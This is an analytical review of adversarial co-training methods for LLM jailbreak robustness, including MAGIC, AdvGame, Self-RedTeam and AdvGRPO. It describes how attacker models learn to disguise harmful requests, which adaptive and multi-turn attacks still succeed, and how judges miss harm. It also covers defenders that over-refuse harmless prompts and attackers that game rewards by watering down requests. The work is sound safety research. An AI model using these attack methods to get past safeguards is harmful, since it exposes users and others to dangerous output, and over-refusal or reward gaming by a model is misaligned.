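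The success rate of WildJailbreak attacks fell from 39.0% to 4.6%, and over-refusal on a hard set of harmless prompts fell from 45.3% to 9.9%. Training the conversation agent alone with the same reward brought these rates to 13.2% and 11.9%, so the second agent mainly improved safety. Training both agents together mattered more for over-refusal, which was 22.4% when Zhang and colleagues trained only the feedback agent. The attack success rate in that case was 8.1%.

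WaltzRL needs the second agent to check every answer, although that agent flagged answers for revision on only 6.7% of ordinary prompts. An attacker has to get past both agents, but neither was trained against an attacker that learns. The training attacks came from WildJailbreak, and all three safety tests used fixed prompts, so the low attack success rates do not show how the pair would handle an attacker that adapts to its feedback.

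## MAGIC: taking turns, with a prepared attacker

AdvGame updates its attacker and defender in the same step. MAGIC, which Wen and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, also keeps the two models separate, but trains only one at a time. The attacker gets supervised training before the game starts. In the ablations, the most useful part of the work, the full method lets through more attacks than simpler versions of it but refuses fewer harmless requests.

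### Teaching a safe model to attack

When Wen and colleagues used an ordinary Llama 3.1 8B as the attacker, it often refused to rewrite harmful seeds. Reinforcement learning cannot easily correct this, because four refusals in a group usually all receive the same reward. AdvGame addressed the problem for Llama by using an abliterated attacker. Wen and colleagues instead trained the attacker to imitate finished examples.

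The harmful examples come from *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a refusal test with 440 unsafe instructions, each rewritten in 20 styles. Six styles change the manner of writing, for instance to slang or technical language. Five use persuasion, such as an appeal to expert opinion. Four encode the text, and five translate it. This gives 8,800 pairs of a plain request and its disguised version, but the pairs don't include the reasoning that leads from one to the other. Wen and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write that reasoning in the first person, as if the attacker were thinking aloud. The attacker then learned to produce the reasoning followed by the rewrite.

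For the harmless examples, MAGIC took 20,000 plain requests from WildJailbreak and had another large model, Qwen2.5-Max, make them look like attacks. If it used both collections in full, about 69% of the warm-up was disguised harmless requests, so the attacker had at least as much practice at provoking needless refusals as at provoking harm.

Other kinds of co-training need similar preparation. *Peer Pressure* (Pahwa, Ge and colleagues, 2026) trains one set of models to hide security flaws in code and another to find them. The game starts only once the attacker produces a working, exploitable change in at least 25% of attempts. At a 25% success rate, an attacker would get no signal from 32% of GRPO's groups of four.

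### One side learns at a time

Each step of the game takes 64 of the 30,000 WildJailbreak seeds. What the program samples depends on whose turn it is to learn.

1. In the defender's turn, the attacker is frozen and writes one attack for each seed. The defender answers every attack four times, the judge scores the answers, and GRPO compares the four answers to the same attack.
2. In the attacker's turn, the defender is frozen. The attacker writes four attacks for each seed and the defender answers each one once. GRPO compares the four attacks on the same seed.

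Either way, each step produces 256 scored answers. The defender goes first, and the roles swap every 15 steps, so the defender faces 960 attacks from a fixed attacker in each turn. Wen and colleagues planned for 300 steps and list an early stop at step 200. Their released code can also use the attack success rate to decide when to swap. They intend the alternation to approximate a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the defender gives its best response to every possible prompt, including those the attacker would never write.

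The judge is Qwen3Guard, and answers it labels "controversial" count as harmful. Avoiding harm is worth 1 point and correctly choosing whether to refuse is worth 0.5, which gives the following rewards.

| Seed | Defender's response | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refuses | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| Harmful | Gives a harmless answer | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Harmful | Gives a harmful answer | −1.5 | +1.5 |
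| Harmless | Gives a harmless answer | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| Harmless | Refuses | +0.5 | −0.5 |

The attacker also gains or loses 0.5 for its format. Unlike Self-RedTeam and AdvGame, MAGIC has no reward for staying faithful to the seed. If the attacker waters down a harmful request until the defender can answer it harmlessly, the attacker earns −0.5, a full point more than it earns for a faithful attack that the defender refuses. Against a defender that refuses almost everything harmful, watering down may be the easiest way to score better. Wen and colleagues' released code has a setting that would remove this incentive by judging refusals against the rewritten prompt, but the formula in the paper uses the seed.

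Wen and colleagues also set the weight of the KL penalty to zero, so the penalty doesn't keep the attacker's prompts close to ordinary language.

### Results on three models

The table gives percentages before and after training. The first three result columns show attack success rates, and the next two show the share of harmless prompts answered.

| Model | WildGuardTest attacks | WildJailbreak attacks | DAN attacks | Disguised harmless prompts | XSTest | AlpacaEval 2 |
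|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.5 → 2.3 | 70.1 → 19.8 | 32.7 → 4.3 | 99.2 → 96.8 | 94.0 → 94.5 | 33.7 → 33.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 22.8 → 0.9 | 58.3 → 7.6 | 17.3 → 0.3 | 100.0 → 94.4 | 93.6 → 88.8 | 38.1 → 31.0 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 18.7 → 1.2 | 65.9 → 14.7 | 51.7 → 5.0 | 99.2 → 96.8 | 90.8 → 93.2 | 24.2 → 24.1 |

These are large reductions, and the two smaller models kept their general abilities. The 14-billion-parameter model declined more, losing 7 points on AlpacaEval and falling from 80.1% to 78.2% on the instruction-following test IFEval and from 38.1% to 33.7% on graduate-level science questions. The Self-RedTeam model of the same size scored 42.5% on AlpacaEval in the same comparison. One likely reason for the difference is that Self-RedTeam mixes in supervised training on ordinary conversation, while MAGIC trains its defender by reinforcement learning alone.

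For the Qwen models, Qwen3Guard both supplied the rewards and judged these tests. Wen and colleagues also gave Qwen2.5-7B the 320 plain harmful requests from HarmBench and had both Qwen3Guard and GPT-4o score the answers. The two judges nearly agreed on the original model, with Qwen3Guard rating 25.0% of answers harmful and GPT-4o 25.6%. On the trained model, GPT-4o rated far more answers harmful than Qwen3Guard did, at 13.4% against 1.9%, or about 43 answers against 6.

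Wen and colleagues attribute such differences to GPT-4o's finer and more rigorous scoring. That does not explain why the judges agreed before training, especially since an answer needed GPT-4o's highest harm score to count as harmful. The defender may have learned to write harmful answers that Qwen3Guard misses, or the harm may have come late in long answers, since Qwen3Guard saw only the first 512 tokens. By GPT-4o's count, training roughly halved harmful answers to plain requests, while Qwen3Guard's figures suggest that it almost eliminated them.

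### Attacks that still work

GPT-4o also judged five attacks that adapt to the defender. All five succeeded less often against MAGIC's Qwen2.5-7B than against the original model or Self-RedTeam's version. GCG's success rate, for example, fell from 43.9% to 11.3%, and PAIR's from 44.4% to 25.3%. But AutoDAN-turbo, which builds a library of strategies as it attacks, still succeeded 54.69% of the time, down from 75%. It succeeded less often against the 14-billion-parameter model (30.3%) and Llama (26.6%).

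These attacks used fairly little compute. PAIR and TAP used a 7-billion-parameter model to write prompts and had only three rounds to improve each one, so an attacker with more rounds would probably succeed more often. On Llama, a defense called Self-Eval gave much of the same protection without any training, by having the model reread its own answer and block it if it looks harmful. PAIR succeeded 21.6% of the time against Self-Eval and 20.9% against MAGIC. The gap was wide only for AutoDAN-turbo, which succeeded 35.3% of the time against Self-Eval and 26.6% against MAGIC. On the smaller Qwen model, MAGIC was clearly better than Self-Eval against every attack.

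Multi-turn conversations remain the largest weakness. To test the defender against X-Teaming, Wen and colleagues used 158 harmful requests with ten prepared attack plans for each, and counted a request as broken if any plan worked within three turns. Training lowered the attack success rate only from 94.9% (150 requests) to 85.4% (135 requests). The success rate of individual plans fell from 50.7% to 43.0%. The warm-up contained no multi-turn conversations, and Wen and colleagues enabled multi-turn play only by changing the attacker's instructions. This change may not be enough to teach the attacker the gradual approach that X-Teaming uses.

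### What the game adds

To find out which parts of MAGIC matter, Wen and colleagues trained three simpler versions. The first has no attacker, so the defender trains on plain seeds. The second keeps the warmed-up attacker frozen. In the third, the attacker learns during the game but had no warm-up (for Llama, this attacker is an abliterated model). Each cell contains the percentage for Qwen2.5-7B, then for Llama 3.1 8B.

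| Version | WildJailbreak attacks | Disguised harmless prompts answered | XSTest | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70.1 / 65.9 | 99.2 / 99.2 | 94.0 / 90.8 | 33.7 / 24.2 |
| No game | 12.7 / 7.3 | 49.6 / 51.2 | 99.6 / 96.4 | 34.5 / 9.3 |
| Frozen attacker | 12.7 / 2.8 | 91.6 / 68.0 | 81.2 / 74.4 | 23.5 / 19.3 |
| No warm-up | 8.0 / 4.1 | 87.6 / 84.0 | 88.8 / 87.6 | 28.2 / 25.7 |
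| Full MAGIC | 19.8 / 28.1 | 96.8 / 95.6 | 94.5 / 96.4 | 33.2 / 24.1 |

The full method has the highest attack success rate of the four trained versions on both models. Training on plain requests without any opponent blocks more of these attacks and takes less compute, but the resulting defender refuses about half of the harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks. It answers nearly all of XSTest's plain harmless questions, so it isn't cautious in general. It seems to have learned to treat oddly worded prompts as dangerous.

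MAGIC's rewards make this a sensible policy for a defender that cannot tell the two kinds of disguised prompt apart. Suppose it assigns probability p to a prompt being harmful. Under the rewards above, refusing earns 1.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5 + p on average, while answering as asked earns −1.5p + 1.5(1 − p) = 1.5 − 3p. Refusing is better whenever p is above 1/4, and a defender that has never seen a disguised harmless request has little basis for a p below that. The game supplies such requests and rewards refusing them less than answering them, so the defender has to learn to distinguish them from disguised harmful ones.

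Liu and colleagues' Qwen defender trained on fixed prompts had the opposite problem. It already answered nearly all the disguised harmless prompts, and self-play mainly reduced successful attacks. Both results make sense if training on plain requests leaves a defender unable to tell harmful disguised requests from harmless ones. It may then answer most disguised requests or refuse many, depending on the judge and the rewards. In MAGIC it refused many, so the game mainly reduces over-refusal.

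Letting the attacker learn makes a larger difference on Llama than on Qwen. On Qwen, training against a frozen attacker raises the share of disguised harmless prompts answered from 49.6% to 91.6%, and letting the attacker learn adds only another 5 points. On Llama, the frozen attacker adds 17 points and learning adds 28. But a model can also raise this share by answering more prompts of every kind, and the full method's higher attack success rate suggests that some of its gain comes from being more permissive.

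One way to check is to average the share of attacks resisted and the share of disguised harmless prompts answered. A defender that becomes more permissive without getting better at telling the prompts apart loses on the first and gains on the second. On Qwen, the averages are 68.5% without a game, 89.5% with the frozen attacker, 89.8% without the warm-up and 88.5% for full MAGIC. By this measure, having an attacker adds at least 20 points, but training it makes no visible difference. On Llama, the version without a warm-up averages 90.0%, ahead of full MAGIC at 83.8% and the frozen attacker at 82.6%.

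The stronger evidence for a learning attacker is in the last two columns. Defenders trained against the frozen attacker refused many of XSTest's plain harmless questions and became worse at conversation, while full MAGIC avoided both problems. Wen and colleagues explain that the defender gradually becomes too cautious without an opponent that adapts. They do not test whether the disguised harmless prompts already in WildJailbreak would have the same effect as a learning attacker, though using them would take much less compute.

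Some of these figures are uncertain. The summary of the Qwen ablations gives 12.7% for the version without a game, but the full results in the appendix give 2.4%. The 12.7% may be a copying error, since the frozen attacker has the same figure. If so, the gap between full MAGIC and the simplest version is even wider. For Llama, full MAGIC's attack success rate on WildJailbreak is 14.7% in the main results but 28.1% in the ablations. Using the lower figure and the compliance rate reported with it, full MAGIC's average would be 91.1%, slightly above the version without a warm-up. Wen and colleagues don't report how much results vary across repeated runs, so small differences may be chance.

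### Attackers and defenders from different stages

As with AdvEvo-MARL, a falling attack success rate during training may mean that the defender is getting stronger or that the attacker is getting weaker. Pahwa and colleagues warn that a defender's reward keeps rising when its opponent stops improving. Cross-play can distinguish the two explanations. Both models are saved at several points in training, and every saved attacker is tested against every saved defender. The results are usually drawn as a heatmap, with pairs from the same point in training along the diagonal.

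Suppose the early attacker beats the early defender 30% of the time, and the late attacker beats the late defender 5% of the time. If the late attacker beats the early defender 50% of the time, both sides have improved and the defender has improved more. If it beats the early defender only 10% of the time, the attacker has become weaker. The grid can also show forgetting, where a late defender loses to an attacker that an earlier defender could resist.

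Wen and colleagues made such a heatmap with 320 HarmBench requests. They report that the attacker improved early on and the defender quickly adapted. Later the attacker found fewer openings, which they interpret as the game approaching an equilibrium.

A later test suggests that the attacker had also deteriorated. *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a successor to MAGIC by an overlapping team, tested different attackers by having each rewrite 600 harmful requests once and sending the results to four models outside the training game. An untrained attacker succeeded 33.5% of the time on average. MAGIC's attacker reached 43.9% at step 150 but only 14.3% at step 300, when it did worse than the untrained attacker against all four models. With an attacker this weak, the game would look settled whether or not the defender had become hard to beat. Step 300 is later than the early stopping point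 that Wen and colleagues list, so their finished models may have avoided the worst of the decline.

Yu and colleagues blame the decline on the attacker settling into a few strategies. They sorted its last prompts into a grid of 12 kinds of harm and 10 styles, and the prompts covered 55 of the 120 cells. The entropy of the distribution was 3.38, equivalent to an even spread over about 29 cells. The equivalent figure for DACE's own attacker, which kept improving, was only 32, so a lack of variety seems unlikely to be the whole explanation. The results would also fit an attacker that had watered down its requests, since a prompt that no longer asks for anything harmful should fail against every model. Comparing the late prompts with their seeds would show whether this happened.

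The same test raises a question about the warm-up. In the MAGIC paper, the trained attacker succeeds on 58.0% of requests against Qwen2.5-7B and 64.2% against Mistral 7B, which Wen and colleagues present as evidence that its skills transfer. Those figures and the ones for the other models are identical to Yu and colleagues' results for a MAGIC attacker trained *without* the warm-up. That attacker's success rate averaged 47.3% across the four models, higher than the warmed-up attacker's at either stage.

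If that labelling is right, the warm-up does not help defenders in the way Wen and colleagues suggest, by producing stronger attacks. It may instead help because its many disguised harmless requests prepare the attacker to give the defender better practice at answering. Wen and colleagues say that the attacker's exploration is highly sensitive to the warm-up and to the attacker's capacity. Bullwinkel and colleagues found some support for the role of capacity when a 14-billion-parameter attacker produced a more robust defender than a 7-billion-parameter one.

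### Did the attacker invent new tactics?

Wen and colleagues claim that the attacker discovers "novel, previously unseen combinatorial strategies". In one of their examples, the attacker gives the request a fictional speaker and then translates the whole prompt. Role play and translation are both among the 20 styles in the warm-up, so only the combination is new. In another example, the attacker combines an academic pretext with an invented authority and milder terms.

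To look for a wider pattern, MAGIC used a 72-billion-parameter model to classify the attacker's prompts every 20 steps. An attacker without the warm-up came to rely on a few tactics. An attacker with the warm-up came to use a broader mix than the SORRY-Bench examples, with more prompts that stacked several conditions or claimed a legitimate purpose. This is reasonable evidence that reinforcement learning changed which tactics the attacker used.

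The comparison is weaker evidence of invention because it covers only the harmful warm-up data. The attacker also imitated 20,000 harmless rewrites, which may contain the supposedly new tactics. The comparison also lacks a sample of the attacker's own prompts from just after the warm-up, so it cannot show which combinations the attacker could already produce. Wen and colleagues don't report how often combinations occur or whether they succeed more often than single tactics. *DARWIN* (2026) also points out that MAGIC's attacker combines tactics only implicitly and does not use feedback from a failed attempt to choose the next combination. DARWIN's own attack later succeeded more than 92% of the time against the released MAGIC defenders.

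## What an equilibrium would guarantee

When MAGIC's attacker began to find fewer openings, Wen and colleagues took this as a sign that the game was approaching an equilibrium. Both they and Liu and colleagues prove that a defender at equilibrium is safe against every possible prompt, which no test on a finite set of prompts could establish. Paulus and colleagues, by contrast, argue that AdvGame's only equilibrium makes unsafe answers rarer but doesn't eliminate them.

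### Self-RedTeam's theorem

In the idealized game, the attacker sends a prompt, the defender answers, and the judge gives the defender a score between −1 and 1. The attacker receives the opposite score. Liu and colleagues assume that an unsafe answer scores −1, a safe one scores at least 0, and a refusal scores exactly 0 because it is safe but unhelpful. Their Theorem 1 states that at a Nash equilibrium, the defender's answer to any prompt scores at least 0.

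The proof is by contradiction.

1. Suppose the equilibrium defender gives an unsafe answer to some prompt.
2. An attacker that always sent this prompt would hold the defender's score to −1.
3. At equilibrium the attacker can't gain by switching strategy, so its current strategy must already hold the defender to −1.
4. But a defender that refuses everything scores 0 against any attacker. The defender would gain by switching, so this was not an equilibrium.

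The prompt in the first step can be any prompt the attacker could switch to, even one it never uses, which is why the theorem covers every prompt.

### What changes when answers are sampled

The proof assumes that the defender gives one fixed answer to each prompt. This is true in Liu and colleagues' safety tests, where the model always chooses the most probable token, but not during training, where it samples. Wen and colleagues point out that for a defender that samples, the same steps show only that its *average* score on each prompt is at least 0.

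Suppose the attacker sends the same harmful request every time, and no answer to it scores better than a refusal. The defender refuses and scores 0. On a second prompt, which the attacker never sends, the defender would be helpful half the time (+1) and unsafe half the time (−1), for an average of 0. This is a Nash equilibrium because the attacker gains nothing by switching to the second prompt, and the defender gains nothing by improving its answers to a prompt it never receives. Yet anyone who tries the second prompt has an even chance of getting an unsafe answer.

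More generally, let V be the defender's average score at equilibrium, called the value of the game. If the defender gives an unsafe answer to some prompt with probability p, its average score on that prompt is at most (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p. That average can't be less than V, so p is at most (1 − V) ÷ 2. This limit is 25% when V is 0.5 and 50% when V is 0. V is 0 whenever the attacker can find a prompt for which a refusal is the best answer.

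Refusing everything is then also an equilibrium strategy, even if helpful answers to other prompts would score higher. In *Reflections and Fragments*, La Malfa and colleagues prove a similar result for games that score only safety, and conclude that a defender can be at equilibrium without being useful.

### MAGIC's best answer to every prompt

MAGIC aims for the stricter subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the defender responds as well as it can to every prompt, including those the attacker never uses, and the attacker plays its best strategy against that defender.

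By Theorem 3.2, if every prompt has a refusal or other safe fallback that scores at least 0, then every answer the defender might give, however rarely, also scores at least 0. To prove this, let M be the highest score available on an arbitrary prompt.

1. The fallback scores at least 0, so M is at least 0.
2. The defender could earn M by always giving a top-scoring answer, so its best strategy must average M.
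3. No answer scores more than M, so a single lower-scoring answer with any probability would pull the average below M.
4. Every answer the defender might give therefore scores exactly M, which is at least 0.

(A highest score exists because MAGIC limits answers to 6,144 tokens, so the number of possible answers is finite.)

This closes the gap in the earlier example. The helpful answer to the second prompt scores 1, so M is 1, and a defender that averages 0 there isn't giving its best answer. The stricter notion also rules out blanket refusal. Under MAGIC's rewards, answering a harmless request earns 1.5 and refusing it earns 0.5, so a defender that refuses everything isn't playing its best strategy.

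But the proof of Theorem 3.2 never uses the condition on the attacker, because the definition already requires the defender to be perfect on every prompt. In Theorem 1, by contrast, the defender has to be safe everywhere because the attacker can switch. Theorem 3.2 therefore shows only that a defender that maximized the reward everywhere would be safe. It gives no reason to think that training against an attacker produces such a defender.

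A language model can't satisfy the conclusion exactly either, because ordinary sampling gives every token, and therefore every unsafe answer, at least a tiny probability. AdvGame's equilibrium allows for this.

### AdvGame's equilibrium under a KL penalty

In AdvGame, both models maximize their reward minus β times the KL penalty. Paulus and colleagues treat each prompt as having its own table of answer probabilities. The penalty gives the defender's objective a single maximum for each prompt, and with that defender fixed, the attacker's objective also has a single maximum. These two optimal strategies form the only equilibrium.

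The penalty also solves the problem of unused prompts. It makes the attacker keep some probability on every seed-faithful prompt that its original version could write, so the defender has a reason to optimize its answer to each one.

The best defender follows the formula behind DPO: it multiplies the original model's probability for each answer by e^(reward/β), then rescales the results. For any two answers a and b, this gives

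π(a) ÷ π(b) = π_ref(a) ÷ π_ref(b) × e^((R(a) − R(b)) ÷ β)

Unsafe answers therefore become less likely, but their probability never reaches zero.

Suppose the original model answers a certain attack unsafely 30% of the time, and safe answers earn 2 points more than unsafe ones. With β = 1, the odds of an unsafe answer fall from 0.3 ÷ 0.7 = 0.429 to 0.429 × e^(−2) = 0.058, which is a probability of 0.058 ÷ 1.058 = 5.5%. An attacker who sends the prompt 100 times gets at least one unsafe answer with probability 1 − (1 − 0.055)^100, or more than 99%.

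| β | Unsafe answers | At least one in 100 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 99.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 54% |
| 0.1 | about 1 in a billion | about 1 in 11 million |

AdvGame's experiments used β = 0.1, which makes the remaining risk negligible if the rewards for safe and unsafe answers differ by 2 points. AdvGame defines rewards through the judge's choices between two answers, so the difference depends on how often the judge prefers the safe one. A 2-point difference means that the judge prefers it 88% of the time. If the judge prefers it only 55% of the time, the difference is 0.2 points. Dividing 0.2 by β gives 2, so the best defender is still unsafe 5.5% of the time.

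### If the judge is wrong

These results all concern the judge's scores, so a strategy that is optimal under a mistaken judge can be harmful. If the judge in the last example preferred the unsafe answer 55% of the time, the best defender would give that answer 76% of the time, up from 30% before training. A small β reduces the risk when the judge is right, but it also amplifies the judge's mistakes.

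The audit in *A Coin Flip for Safety* suggests that judge errors account for some of one attack's reported success. The paper also warns that adversarial training could make judges even less reliable.

A correct judge of single answers can also miss harm that builds up over a conversation. La Malfa and colleagues study attacks that split a harmful goal into questions that are each innocent alone. The same final question might come from an honest user or complete an attack. A defender that sees only this question can be certain of preventing harm only by refusing to answer, which also fails the honest user. Remembering a fixed number of recent prompts doesn't solve the problem in general, because the revealing prompt may have come earlier. A running summary of the conversation can work, but a perfect one may need exponentially many possible states.

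### If a refusal scores below zero

Both safety theorems assume that a refusal scores at least 0 on every prompt and that an unsafe answer scores below 0. MAGIC's rewards meet both conditions even on harmless requests, where a refusal earns 0.5 and a harmful answer earns −0.5 (−1 for the harm and +0.5 for not refusing).

Liu and colleagues don't publish the corresponding values for Self-RedTeam, but the reward for avoiding harm has to be larger than the reward for correctly choosing whether to refuse. If the two were equal, a harmful answer to a harmless prompt would score 0 and count as safe under the theorem. If the refusal reward were larger, refusing a harmless prompt would score below 0 and the proof would fail.

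### Extra rewards as constraints

Self-RedTeam's format and faithfulness rewards fall outside the zero-sum game that the theorem describes. Liu and colleagues reply that these terms can be seen as constraints on the allowed strategies. Both players must follow the format, attackers must remain able to write harmless prompts, and defenders must not refuse harmless requests. They say the game is still zero-sum within these limits, so the theorem applies "verbatim". The extra rewards act as penalties for breaking the constraints. Infinitely large penalties would enforce the constraints exactly, and sufficiently large finite ones would keep the error bounded.

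This is a reasonable way to connect the theorem to the training, but the proof doesn't apply as written. It relies on a defender that refuses everything, which the constraints forbid, and an attacker that always sends the same prompt, which they may also forbid.

The proof can probably be repaired for harmful prompts. The attacker could send the problematic prompt only when it receives a harmful seed, and the defender could refuse only harmful prompts. However, this repair assumes that the defender can already tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, which is much of what training is supposed to teach it. The reply also omits the KL penalty and the supervised training on ordinary conversations, which are both part of Self-RedTeam's full objective.

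### If training doesn't converge

Liu and colleagues state that Theorem 1 describes an equilibrium and is "not a guarantee of convergence to one". Wen and colleagues say that an exact equilibrium is generally intractable for language models.

A simple game shows how training can miss an equilibrium even when both sides always move in the right direction. Suppose the attacker chooses between two disguises and the defender guards against one of them, winning if it guesses correctly. At equilibrium, both choose evenly. Let a be how far the attacker's probability of using the first disguise is above one half, and d how far the defender's probability of guarding against it is. The defender wants to raise d when a is positive, while the attacker wants to lower a when d is positive. With a step size of 0.1, each update is

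new a = a − 0.1 × d

new d = d + 0.1 × a

The squared distance from equilibrium, a² + d², grows by exactly 1% at every step. The players spiral away from the equilibrium, and their distance from it doubles about every 139 steps until a probability reaches its limit.

*GARIP* (2026) and *EMAgnet* (2026) both call this cycling a central problem in zero-sum self-play. A common remedy is to penalize each player for moving away from a reference strategy, much as the KL penalty does. With a fixed reference, the players reach the equilibrium of the penalized game, which differs slightly from that of the original game. *The Harder Path* (2026) explains that a stronger penalty speeds up convergence but may proportionally increase how much a player could still gain by switching strategies. *GARIP* instead uses a running average of past strategies as the reference, and proves convergence from starting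 points close to the equilibrium. Its experiments cover games such as Connect Four and Othello, which are far smaller than a game played in free text.

Self-RedTeam uses a weak KL penalty of 0.01, and MAGIC uses none. Yu and colleagues argue that deep reinforcement learning pushes games like MAGIC's into local optima, where the attacker repeats a few successful strategies and the defender forgets how to resist earlier attacks. Even with a unique equilibrium, the defender's validation performance in AdvGame's GRPO version became erratic and declined.

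Getting close to equilibrium would still be useful. Suppose neither side could gain more than 0.05 by switching strategies in Self-RedTeam's idealized game. The defender could always refuse and score 0, so its average score is at least −0.05, and its average on any single prompt is at least −0.10. If its safe answers to a harmful prompt are refusals worth 0, it is unsafe on that prompt at most 10% of the time. It is difficult to show that the attacker's possible gain is this small. Running PAIR or another adaptive attack only gives a lower bound on that gain, since a better attacker may exist.

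Liu and colleagues offer indirect evidence that training came close to equilibrium. The defender's rate of harmless responses settled near 100%, which they say suggests that the penalties were strong enough. But that rate was measured in the training game, against the defender's own attacker. On WildJailbreak, at least 21% of attacks succeeded against every finished model, even by the training judge's labels, so the models lacked the safety that Theorem 1 predicts at equilibrium.

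### Prompts that training never reaches

MAGIC's defender would learn from at most 9,600 attacks over the 300 planned steps. The attacker's warm-up uses 20 rewriting styles, which can be combined three at a time in 1,140 ways. Applying each combination to the 440 requests in SORRY-Bench would give about 500,000 prompts, before any variation in wording. Some combinations make no sense, such as translating a prompt into three languages at once, but the remaining prompts would still far outnumber the training attacks.

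*A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (2026) models this advantage mathematically. The attacker benefits from the number of ways it can combine its skills, and increasing the defender's capacity isn't enough to overcome that benefit. The paper's proposed defense instead misleads the attacker, which removes the combinatorial term from the attacker's advantage.

A defender doesn't need to see every combination if it learns what harmful requests have in common. The proofs don't cover whether it will, because they assume the defender can choose its answers to each prompt independently. A real network uses the same weights for all prompts, so learning to refuse one changes its answers to others. If it can't distinguish certain harmful prompts from harmless ones, it has to treat them alike. Under MAGIC's rewards, answering such prompts earns a higher average reward than refusing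 them as long as fewer than a quarter are harmful. A defender could therefore earn the highest reward its network allows and still give harmful answers.

Paulus and colleagues also define the best answer for AdvGame's ideal defender using the original seed and whether that seed was harmful, but the trained defender sees only the rewritten prompt. If the attacker turns a harmful and a harmless seed into the same text, only the ideal defender can answer them differently.

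## AdvGRPO: attacker strength, attack variety and a side-by-side comparison

A defender learns only from the attacks its opponent writes, so the outcome of co-training depends on how strong and varied those attacks are. AdvGRPO, which Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published in June 2026, provides evidence on both. Like MAGIC, it uses separate models, GRPO and alternating updates. But it prepares the attacker with reinforcement learning instead of worked examples, and it scores the attacker on several scales.

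### Training the attacker alone

In the first stage, the target model stays frozen while the attacker learns. The attacker receives a harmful request and an instruction describing an attack strategy, then writes a single message. The target is OpenAI's GPT-4.1, because Bullwinkel and colleagues found that attacks learned against a relatively strong model also worked better on other models.

The attacker can then move on to conversations. It sends a message, reads the reply and writes its next message in response. The judge scores every reply, and the conversation ends after three turns or as soon as a reply scores above 0.9 out of 1. SEMA, an earlier attacker, writes all its messages in advance, so it can't adjust them after a refusal.

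Each turn is a separate training example with its own score, so the attacker can learn which message worked. But a harmless opening question that makes a later request succeed gets little credit, because the reply to it contains nothing harmful. A second score, which rates how well the messages build on one another, partly corrects this.

The table shows the attackers' success rates, in percent, on HarmBench requests against GPT-4.1 before and after training. Conversations could last up to five turns.

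| Attacker | Single message | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.0 → 69.5 | 37.0 → 84.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 33.0 → 79.5 | 60.0 → 91.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, with reasoning | 0.5 → 71.0 | – |

A SEMA attacker built from the same 14-billion-parameter model reached 84.5% in conversation. SEMA did slightly better on AdvBench, at 92.5% to 90.0%, but both attackers had trained on AdvBench requests. Reading the replies may therefore help most with unfamiliar requests. However, the two systems also differ in other ways, and Bullwinkel and colleagues don't test their attacker without access to the replies.

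Removing a model's refusals does not make it a good attacker. An abliterated Llama succeeded with only 14.0% of its single messages. Qwen2.5-14B's success rate fell from 33.0% to 25.5% after a procedure that strips out safety training. AdvGame's Llama attacker also started as an abliterated model, and Paulus and colleagues thought it remained too weak.

### Scoring several things at once

GPT-4.1 also serves as the judge. It grades text from 0 to 10 on several qualities, and a formula combines the grades into a score between 0 and 1. The attack score rates the defender's reply:

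attack score = relevance × (harm + detail) ÷ 200

A reply that ignores the request has a relevance of 0, so its attack score is 0. A fully relevant, detailed and harmless reply can still score 10 × (0 + 10) ÷ 200 = 0.5. The defender's reward on a harmful request is 1 minus the attack score, so a short refusal earns more than a long safe answer whenever the judge rates the answer as relevant.

The attacker's message gets a prompt score:

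prompt score = faithfulness × (use of the strategy + fluency) ÷ 200

The faithfulness score multiplies the rest of the reward, so the attacker gains little by switching to an easier request. Attackers that reason before writing get a third score, which falls to zero if the reasoning turns into a refusal.

AdvGRPO gives the attack score twice the weight of the prompt score. In a plain weighted sum, however, a score that varies little has little influence, whatever its weight. Take four attacks on the same request:

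| Attack | Attack score | Prompt score | Weighted sum | Advantage from the sum | Advantage after separate normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.55 | +0.73 | −0.45 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 | −1.21 | −1.34 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.65 | +1.21 | +1.34 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.25 | −0.73 | +0.45 |

The sum of the attack score and half the prompt score has a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.206, so attack 1 gets (0.55 − 0.40) ÷ 0.206 = +0.73. Attack 4 was twice as effective as attack 1 but gets −0.73, because the prompt scores vary much more than the attack scores.

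AdvGRPO takes its solution from GDPO, an existing method that normalizes each score within the group before adding them. The attack scores have a mean of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.05, so they become −1, −1, +1 and +1. The prompt scores become +1, −1, +1 and −1. Adding half of the second set to the first gives −0.5, −1.5, +1.5 and +0.5. A final step rescales these values across the training batch. If the batch held only these four attacks, this step would divide the values by 1.118, giving the last column. Training now makes attack 4 more likely and attack 1 less likely.

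Like GRPO itself, separate normalization can magnify noise, for instance if the difference between 0.10 and 0.20 were only inconsistency in the judge's grading.

The defender benefits less directly. Each group of its answers gets only one kind of score, for safety or for helpfulness, so there are no scores to separate. Most of any improvement in the defender must come from facing a better attacker.

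### Why a weak attacker stalls training

Co-training starts with the prepared attacker and an ordinary Qwen2.5-7B defender. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that the defender dominates when neither model is prepared first, since deflecting a weak attack is easier than inventing a strong one. AdvGRPO compares single messages in groups of eight. If one attack in 20 succeeds, 66% of these groups contain no successful attack, and neither model learns much from them.

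Against a prepared attacker, the defender often loses at first, which gives it plenty to learn from. Its safety score then rises, and both models' rewards level off after about 500 steps.

All the defenders in the results below trained against single messages. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report how well a defender performs after training against their conversational attacker.

The attacker rewrites only the harmful requests, which make up half of the defender's training, and leaves the harmless ones in plain form. A defender trained with AdvGRPO could therefore earn high rewards by refusing anything that looks disguised, a shortcut that Self-RedTeam closes. The compliance results suggest that this happened only to a limited extent.

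### Taking turns or learning together

Like MAGIC, AdvGRPO trains only one model at a time. It switches between the attacker and the defender every ten steps. Changes in the learner's reward therefore mostly reflect its own progress, but the learner may adapt too closely to the current version of its opponent.

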